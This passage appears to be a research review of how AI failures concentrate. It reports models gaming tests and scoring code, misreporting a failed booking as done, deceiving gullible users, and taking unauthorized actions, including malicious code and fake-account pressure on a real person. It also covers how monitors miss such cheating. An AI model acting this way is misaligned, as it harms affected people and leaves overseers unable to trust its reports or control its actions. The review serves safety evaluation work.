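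Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open models on 5,000 writing requests at different levels of English. They had a language model translate real Chinese prompts into English, telling it to write well or badly in respects such as vocabulary and organization. Improving one of these by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Going from worst to best in one respect would therefore raise it by at most about 0.4 points.

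This effect is modest, and a model's reaction to poor English may not be the whole cause, since a badly organized request can also be harder to understand. The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but weaker vocabulary and organization in the prompt led to the same weaknesses in the answer. An automated judge scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with those of two human raters.

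Longer conversations give a user's characteristics more time to affect the chatbot's behavior. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) ran 810 mental health conversations between chatbots and simulated users. The chatbots' behavior became more concerning as conversations went on, and the simulated user's profile affected whether a chatbot stayed safe, became riskier or recovered after a bad start.

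*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper speech recognition system on recordings of real people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that can cause long pauses in speech. Whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. This gap is much smaller than the one for Claude and the less educated Iranian user, but 38% of the fabrications were harmful in some way, such as adding violence to an innocent sentence.

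Some gaps between languages are now small. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same 433 engineering questions in English and Persian. The difference in accuracy ranged from 0.2 percentage points in favor of Persian to 2.5 points in favor of English, and overall it was not statistically significant. The models still answered many questions correctly in only one language, but these cases roughly canceled out. The test used exam questions in good Persian, so it doesn't show whether people who write poorly in either language get worse answers.

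### Do different models fail on the same cases?

Someone who gets a bad answer from one model can ask another, but this helps less if the models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

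Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key also raise the figure, since accurate models will agree on a correct answer that the key counts as wrong. The measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often models fail on the same questions.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model answered incorrectly. If each model had been wrong on 70% of the questions, independently of the others, the expected number of such questions would have been about 0.02.

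Newer results suggest that few questions defeat every model, but that shared mistakes are still common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that most models share. The vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On at least 14% of all questions, the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

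Shared errors can also lead every firm to reject the same people. Kim, Garg and colleagues used real resumes and job descriptions to simulate a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Some of this exclusion would happen even without errors. If every firm judged applicants perfectly for the same job, all of them would interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would get no interviews. Comparing the models' ratings with the researchers' own gives better evidence of shared error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the researchers' ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, so if one model underrated an applicant, the other was likely to do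 so too.

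## Is dishonesty concentrated in particular situations?

A model can be dishonest by deceiving a user, misreporting its own work, or cheating on a task when it knows the user didn't want the shortcut. Cheating is the easiest of these to count, because testers can compare what the model did with the rules of the task, but it is harder to establish what the model knew. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or the task was not meant to allow, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. Cheating rates can therefore include some misunderstandings.

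### Cheating by task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. The report gives cheating rates for OpenAI's o3 model on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, its large collection of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a small collection of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

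If RE-Bench runs made up 5% of a combined test, the overall cheating rate would be about 2.2%, and RE-Bench would account for about 70% of the cheating.

In one example, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code had already worked out the correct answer, and o3's program found and returned that answer. The program also interfered with the timer, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

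METR suggests several reasons for the gap between the two sets. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea of bypassing it. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands and work through a task in many steps.

METR also used different methods to detect cheating on RE-Bench and HCAST. On RE-Bench, its staff read the runs with suspiciously high scores, and where they found cheating, they read every run in that group of tasks. Many HCAST tasks are pass or fail, so a high score isn't suspicious. For those, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet flag possible cheating and then reviewed the flagged runs by hand. METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. Both methods found the same two cases, the Claude monitor alone found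 two more, and the search for high scores alone found one. METR warns that its counts may be significant underestimates.

Undetected cheating on HCAST probably doesn't explain most of the gap with RE-Bench. The monitor caught two of the three cases that high scores revealed. If it also caught two-thirds of the cheating on HCAST, the true rate there would be about 1%. Three cases are too few to rely on, but even if the monitor caught only one case in ten, the HCAST rate would be 7%, less than a quarter of the RE-Bench rate. We can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the visible scoring code, because the difficulty and the scaffolding also changed.

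METR tested the effect of instructions by running one RE-Bench task 20 times with each of four additions to the prompt. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. Unclear instructions therefore don't explain the cheating on that task, although METR thinks o3 could probably tell the scientific setting was contrived.

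### Longer tasks and newer models

Cheating has remained common on hard tasks. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. The share among all runs could be lower, since cheating can make a run succeed when it would otherwise have failed.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffolding. The cheating made it almost impossible to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it discarded them. The 71-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours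 because METR had detected cheating in every usable run of several long tasks, so discarding those runs left no data for those tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

AISI looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests, where a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. All five models it tested cheated in some runs, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI calls these rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated.

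In one case, AISI accidentally gave the model an impossible task. The model kept looking for a workaround and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. A single case can't show that impossible tasks cause cheating, but a model has less to lose by cheating when it can't succeed honestly.

A model that often cheats in cybersecurity tests may still be honest in other situations. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 7.8% and 9.1% of the cybersecurity runs, but neither spontaneously sabotaged AI safety research when AISI gave them opportunities to do so. The comparison is imperfect because sabotage is different from taking a shortcut and usually more serious. AISI also tried only a limited number of research scenarios, and it can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized a test.

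### Deception aimed at a few users

Dishonesty can also depend on who the user is. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training can cause this. They trained a small chatbot, Llama 3 8B, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of the users were gullible, meaning they would give a thumbs-up to encouragement. The trained chatbot encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

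The training works in rounds:

1. The chatbot reads a description of the user, which includes hints about their personality, and answers. Its answers are partly random, so a few are more encouraging than others.
2. The simulated user rates the answer. Gullible users tend to approve of encouragement, and other users tend to approve of honest advice.
3. Training makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. Gullible users' descriptions have features in common, so the chatbot can learn to answer them differently without changing how it answers anyone else.
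4. The updated chatbot gives gullible users more encouragement, which produces more approved examples for the next round.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of gullible ones, while encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gullible ones. A model would then get the most approval by giving honest advice to ordinary users and encouragement to gullible ones.

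| Chatbot's behavior | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from gullible users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only gullible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Encouraging everyone would severely lower the chatbot's ratings, but encouraging only gullible users gives the highest average rating. This raises the average by only 1.2 percentage points but raises approval among gullible users by 60. Training responds to individual conversations, so it can strongly reinforce a behavior that hardly affects the average.

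A company watching the average rating would see a slight improvement. If it also checked a random sample of conversations for harmful encouragement, it would find a rate of about 2%, the same as for a chatbot that occasionally gave such encouragement to any kind of user. A test without gullible users could show no harm. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as it had before training.

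They also added safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behavior fell only a little, but the chatbot did better on the standard tests.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book something for a user, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. This deception didn't depend on finding a gullible user, because no user could check. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter out problematic conversations during training, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

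These experiments used small models and simulated users with exaggerated personalities, so they don't show that any commercial chatbot targets vulnerable people. But the thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues analyzed suggest that some real users reward harmful answers.

Williams and colleagues also gave the trained chatbot two conversations that differed only in the user's personality. It encouraged the gullible user but not the independent one. The chatbot could have given both users the same answer, so the difference came from how it had learned in training to treat each type of user.

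### Where models have the opportunity

Most comparisons between situations are less controlled. A model may be caught being dishonest more often in one situation because it has more opportunities to be dishonest, testers are better at detecting dishonesty, or the model is more disposed to be dishonest there.

Severe failures can depend heavily on whether a model has the opportunity to commit them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

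Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is an average rate of less than one in 100 million. But a model can't break into an outside system without a connection to it, and only 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, showed enough signs of internet access for Anthropic to examine them further. The models in these four incidents also had instructions to hack something and lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models. All four incidents came from one partner's tests, so they may reflect that setup more than Claude's willingness to do the same elsewhere.

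Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests with internet access, where one of the four incidents occurred. So the number of known incidents also depended on which transcripts Anthropic searched.

A second case, in July 2026, allows a comparison between models with the same opportunity. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. If the two organizations counted in the same way, the other models did so in one of their 79 runs. Since all the models faced the same challenge, the difference comes from the models. It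 could still partly reflect ability, since a less capable model might be willing to attack but unable to carry it out.

### Replaying the incident

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone uninvolved in the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 treated the person as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an honest mistake could explain this.

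Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary, because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the situation. Another AI model simulated responses from outside systems, so nobody was at risk.

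After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. But with 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs when it carried on with the task. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

This is good evidence that the attacks didn't depend on a lack of information. The opportunity was the same in each version, and Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion when asked, but it behaved differently when it had a task to finish. An honesty test made up only of questions would have missed the problem.

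Several other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the target was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent for the others.

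Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the target was simulated. For example, it cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found was in favor of the target being simulated, which made it acceptable to continue. They call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was wrong. They don't have the information about Mythos 5's training needed to confirm this.

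Williams and colleagues had described a similar effect in their chatbot two years earlier. In its written reasoning, the chatbot usually justified encouraging a harmful habit by claiming that doing so was good for the user.

### Beyond one incident

To see how general the behavior was, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a difficult cybersecurity challenge and a record of failed attempts to solve it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

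| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
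| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5's attacks were spread across most of these scenarios. It ran each scenario five times, so its 60% attack rate means that it attacked at least once in at least 60 of the 100 scenarios. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra attacked in at least 32. But all the scenarios involved hacking, and their designers wrote them to bring out this behavior, so they don't show how often either model would act this way in other kinds of work.

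GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero, but their stated reasons differed. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack if doing so were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong. The limit on how much text Opus 4.8 could process ended about three-quarters of its runs early, so its rate might also be higher with a larger limit.

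GPT-6 Astra took unauthorized action much less often when its instructions stated what was off limits. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used the ten scenarios that had most often led it to misbehave in early tests. The original instructions listed the networks it could attack, and it took unauthorized action in 26 of 50 runs. Adding a line saying that everything else was off limits reduced this to 4 of 49. By contrast, o3 mostly ignored METR's instructions not to cheat, but the tasks and models were too different to explain why.

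In the ten scenarios with the original instructions, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as permission. A supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Dishonesty that testers miss

The evidence overrepresents dishonesty that is easy to recognize. When AISI asked models about their cheating in cybersecurity tests, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Often their written reasoning didn't discuss the cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit justification in the model's reasoning. A monitor that looked only for such justifications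 would miss the other 28%.

A justification can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic concluded one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem acceptable. If models produce such justifications more easily in some situations, monitors will undercount dishonesty in those situations and make it look more concentrated in others.

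Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5 consider whether the 100 scenarios were a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic's newer models did so much more often and attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether these models are less willing to attack or just better at recognizing this kind of test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to people it believed were real.

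## Are failure distributions heavy-tailed in the statistical sense?

"Heavy-tailed failures" can mean three things. The first is concentration, where a small share of prompts causes most failures. The second is heavy-tailed severity, where a few very bad failures account for much of the total harm. The third is that failure probabilities vary across prompts by orders of magnitude, so that one prompt fails once in ten attempts and another once in a million.

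Any of these can be true without the others. Model B's errors all come from 1% of users, but every error could be minor, and the model's failure probability is always either 10% or 0. If p(x) is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tenth of prompts with the highest p(x) cause only 19% of failures. Failures are then only slightly concentrated, yet some prompts fail a thousand times as often as others.

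There is good evidence of concentrated failures in several settings, and some evidence of very unequal failure probabilities on two benchmarks. There is still too little data on losses to know whether the harm from AI failures has a heavy tail.

### The strict definition

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write this as

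e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

A probability can't meet this definition. It never exceeds 1, so P(X > x) is zero for any x above 1, and the product is zero too. The same is true of any score with a fixed maximum. Kwa and colleagues point out that even a language model has only finitely many possible inputs, because the length of text it can read is limited. They therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

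Harm measured in money can grow very large before reaching any limit. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) tested whether losses from cyber incidents follow a power law, in which probability falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in size. They found this plausible, with a factor of 5 to 7. Incidents in each tenfold size range would then cause about 1.4 to 2 times as much total loss as those in the range below, so the largest incidents would dominate total losses.

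The study links 24 catastrophes over 30 years to smaller incidents from insurance claims and uses the number of victims to estimate losses. It forecasts a loss of $100 billion to $250 billion about once in 206 years, which goes far beyond those data. The incidents are also cyber losses in general, not AI failures.

For AI, there are so far only warnings of heavy tails. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), incidents seem to be getting rarer relative to use, but the largest losses per incident seem to be growing, and losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed. If the tail is heavy enough, one loss can exceed all the other losses an insurer covers combined, and selling more policies no longer spreads the risk. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) says that AI catastrophes have been too rare for anyone to estimate how strongly extreme losses occur together.

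### Errors in reward models

Kwa and colleagues studied heavy tails because of how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its original behavior. They measure that distance with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after training.

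Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chatbot learns to give answers that mistakenly receive a reward of at least t in a fraction c/t of cases. This raises the average reward by about c or more, since t × c/t = c. The penalty is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)), where P(X > t) is how often the original chatbot got a reward that high. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks toward zero as t increases. The chatbot's average reward can therefore rise without limit while nearly all its answers stay the same. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true quality of answers, loosening the penalty leads to better answers.

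Kwa and colleagues then looked at two open reward models. Most of the scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores and found nothing a chatbot could easily exploit. These models are now old, and the researchers measured the rewards, not the errors in them, so the result is only weak evidence about current training.

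### Peaks over a threshold

The standard way to measure a tail is called peaks over threshold. A tester scores the severity of every output and picks a high threshold u, such as the score that only 5% of outputs exceed. For each output above the threshold, the excess y is its score minus u. For most common distributions, the excesses come closer to a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises:

P(excess ≤ y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

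Here σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. The tester chooses the values of σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−y/σ), an exponential distribution. When ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|.

| ξ | Kind of tail | Chance of an excess above 10σ | Chance of an excess above 100σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Bounded, with a maximum of 2σ | 0 | 0 |
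| 0 | Exponential | 0.0045% | Practically 0 |
| 0.5 | Heavy | 2.8% | 0.04% |
| 1 | Heavy, with an infinite mean | 9.1% | 1.0% |

The divisor of 5 to 7 for cyber losses corresponds to a ξ of about 1.2 to 1.4. The theoretical average loss is then infinite, and the actual average depends on the largest loss that can occur.

A positive ξ means the tail is heavy, but some heavy tails have a ξ of 0. The lognormal distribution's tail, for example, thins out more slowly than any exponential but faster than any power law. An estimate of 0 therefore counts against a power law but doesn't rule out a heavy tail.

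The tail index ξ describes the shape of a tail, not its size, so two models can have the same ξ even if one has many more severe failures. Like the average error rate, ξ also depends on the prompt distribution. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the same point about tail probabilities in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*.

### Severity at the same error rate

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) measured how severe models' factual mistakes are. It tested 21 open models on 10,000 questions across eight subjects, including law and finance. A language model wrote the questions, some of which were designed to make a model invent an answer. Other language models graded the answers from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A correct answer gets 0, the wrong year for a major event gets 2, and an invented law or court case gets 4.

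To describe how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises, Wang borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm,

where N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. If b is 1, errors at least one point more severe are ten times rarer. If b is 0.5, they are about three times rarer. A smaller b therefore means that severe errors make up more of the total.

Wang treated two models as matched if their error rates were within five percentage points, and as different in severity if their 95% confidence intervals for b did not overlap. Of the 210 pairs of models, 31 met both conditions when models did the grading, and 85 did with what Wang calls human-consensus scores. There were 119 matched pairs, based on the error rates Wang lists for all 10,000 questions.

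The figure of 85 is hard to assess. Wang describes a validation study in which three people rated 519 answers and agreed well, but the human-consensus scores cover 186,521 answers. The count from model graders also depends on how Wang combines the two grades for each answer, and four alternative rules gave between 7 and 58 pairs.

Wang's main example is also weak. DeepSeek V3.2 and Ministral 14B both got 58.6% of questions wrong, but DeepSeek's lower slope (0.655, against 1.122 for Ministral) suggests that its errors are more often severe. Yet Wang's event rates imply that, on about 4,000 questions, each model gave 17 answers with a severity of 3 or more. Ministral gave 73 answers with a severity of 2.5 or more, and DeepSeek gave 44.

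The slopes differ mainly because Wang's method sets a separate cutoff for each model and excludes errors below it. The cutoff was 2.5 for Ministral and much lower for DeepSeek. With a cutoff of 2.5 for both models, the same formula gives slopes of 1.12 and 0.93, and with so few errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Counting severe errors gives better evidence. Wang compared how often matched models gave answers with a severity of 3 or more, and the difference was significant in 58 pairs after correcting for the number of comparisons. In one of the largest gaps, Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 38.7% of questions and EuroLLM 9B on 34.4%, but 6.3% of Gemma's answers were that severe, compared with 1.8% of EuroLLM's. Models graded the severity, and they were often too harsh. A human who checked 340 answers with a grade of 2 thought a third of them deserved 0 or 0.5. Still, some models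 with similar error rates probably make severe errors at different rates.

### The predictions that failed

Wang registered eight criteria in advance, of which three passed and five failed. The main criterion passed, but it required only three matched pairs to differ in slope.

| Prediction | Required | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on easy questions predict which models make the most severe errors on hard ones | Correlation of at least 0.75 | 0.44 |
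| The predicted number of severe errors is within a factor of 1.5 | At least 65% of models | 19% |
| Slope is unrelated to model size | No clear correlation | −0.56 |
| The ranking of models by slope survives a coarser severity scale | Correlation above 0.85 | 0.43 with seven points, 0.16 with five |
| The ranking survives a correction for harsh grading | Correlation above 0.85 | 0.847 |

The first two failures mean that a tester can't use this slope to predict the number of severe errors from mild ones. For 17 of the 21 models, the prediction was too low by more than a factor of 1.5.

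The slope depends heavily on the cutoff. Its correlation with model size was −0.56, which seemed to show that larger models have a larger share of severe errors, but it changed to +0.84 when Wang used a cutoff of 1.5 for every model. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small slips, but a larger share of the errors they do make are severe inventions.

### Heavy tails that disappeared

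Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether ξ can reveal differences between models that simpler statistics miss. Four open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each continued 30,000 pieces of text from a standard toxicity test. A classifier called Detoxify then scored each continuation from 0 to 1. Before these runs, Zhou decided what it would take to claim that two models' tails had different shapes:

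1. Their average scores are practically equal, and so are their averages over the worst tenth of outputs.
2. Both have enough outputs above the threshold, with a minimum of 500.
3. The generalized Pareto distribution fits both sets of excesses.
4. The estimates of ξ stay about the same when the threshold moves slightly.
5. The estimates differ by more than 0.10, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

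No pair met all five conditions, but three results looked like heavy tails or real differences until Zhou checked them.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to the numbers that represent a prompt inside Qwen2.5 3B, and the estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97. The generalized Pareto distribution fitted well with and without the noise. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were almost the same, at 0.907 and 0.916.

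The pilot was too small to tell whether ξ differed between conditions. If n outputs exceed the threshold, the standard error of an estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, and the standard error of the difference between two such estimates is about (1 + ξ)√(2/n). The pilot had 100 outputs above the threshold in each condition, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, nearly as large as the observed difference of 0.28.

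The same formula shows how many prompts a tester needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, Δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

n ≥ 2 × 2.8² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ².

If ξ is near 0 and Δ is 0.10, n is about 1,570. When only 5% of outputs exceed the threshold, reaching that n takes about 31,400 prompts for each model. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many prompts, and so does detecting a difference of 0.10 when ξ is near 1. Zhou's conditions are stricter than this test, and in simulations with about 1,500 outputs above the threshold, those conditions detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time.

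The apparent heavy tails came from the scores' upper limit of 1. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the estimates of ξ for the four models ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, but the generalized Pareto distribution fitted badly for three of them. For Mistral Nemo, raising the threshold to the 99th percentile changed the estimate from 1.21 to −1.01. The average score was below 0.01, so scores above the lower threshold seemed to form a long tail, but many of those above the higher threshold were clustered just below 1.

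Zhou then replaced each score s with its log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no maximum. A score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, and a score of 0.999 becomes 6.9. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, all four estimates were between −0.18 and 0, and the distribution fitted the data for every model.

With log-odds and a threshold at the 97th percentile, the estimates for Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B differed by 0.139, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. No pair passed at the 95th, 96th, 98th or 99th percentile, so a researcher who tried only the 97th could have reported a difference that the other thresholds did not support. Qwen's estimate rose and fell across thresholds with a standard deviation of 0.168, which is larger than the difference between the two models.

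These checks are more useful than Zhou's negative result. Only one of the six pairs had averages close enough to compare, and its estimates differed by 0.095 at the 99th percentile, a threshold that Zhou chose after seeing the data. At that threshold, 30,000 prompts leave about 300 outputs, fewer than Zhou's minimum of 500. With that many outputs, the test can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. Zhou accepts that the test doesn't show the tails have the same shape.

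### Does the objection apply to ERRORQUAKE?

ERRORQUAKE's severity scale stops at 4, so its scores can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense either. Wang acknowledges this and uses "heavy-tailed" to mean that severity falls off more slowly than an exponential over the range of the scale. As evidence, Wang reports that an exponential was the best fit for only four of the 21 models, and that none followed a pure power law. That result alone doesn't show a slower falloff, because a distribution that isn't exponential can also fall off faster than an exponential.

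If error severity in Wang's counts followed an exponential distribution, the number of errors would fall by the same factor from severity 1.5 to 2.5 as from 2.5 to 3.5. For 17 of the 21 models, it fell by a larger factor from 2.5 to 3.5. Some of these counts include only one or two answers, but they suggest that the number of errors usually falls faster than exponentially at the highest severities.

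Scores piling up at the maximum distorted Zhou's early estimates, but this is less of a problem here because no model got the maximum score on more than about 0.4% of its answers. Dependence on the threshold is at least as serious here, since changing the threshold reversed one of Wang's main correlations.

In both studies, the heaviness of the tail also depends on the units. Earthquake magnitudes have an exponential tail, but earthquake energy follows a power law because each step in magnitude multiplies the energy by about 32. ERRORQUAKE has no such conversion from points to harm. For a model with a slope of 1, if each extra point meant ten times as much harm, harm would follow a power law with a ξ of 1, up to the top of the scale. If each point only doubled the harm, ξ would be 0.3.

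Zhou's transformation changes the units in the opposite direction. For scores well below 1, the log-odds are almost the same as the logarithm of the score, and taking the logarithm of a power-law quantity gives an exponential tail. The result shows that the log-odds of toxicity have a light tail on this test. Finding out whether harm also has a light tail would require measuring how much harm each output causes.

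### How unequal prompts produce a power law

Very unequal probabilities can produce a power law even though no probability exceeds 1. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens when a model attempts problems repeatedly. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Across a whole benchmark, however, earlier researchers had found that the share of unsolved problems shrank much more slowly, roughly as a power of k.

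They had found the same pattern with jailbreaking, in which someone tries repeatedly to get a model to comply with a harmful request. An attacker's success is a failure of the model, so p is the per-prompt failure probability in this case.

Let f(p) be the density of p, which describes how common each value is among the prompts. The share of prompts with no success after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

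When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). After many attempts, nearly all the prompts that remain have a p of around 1/k or less, so only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that near zero f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1), for some positive C and b. Substituting u = kp gives

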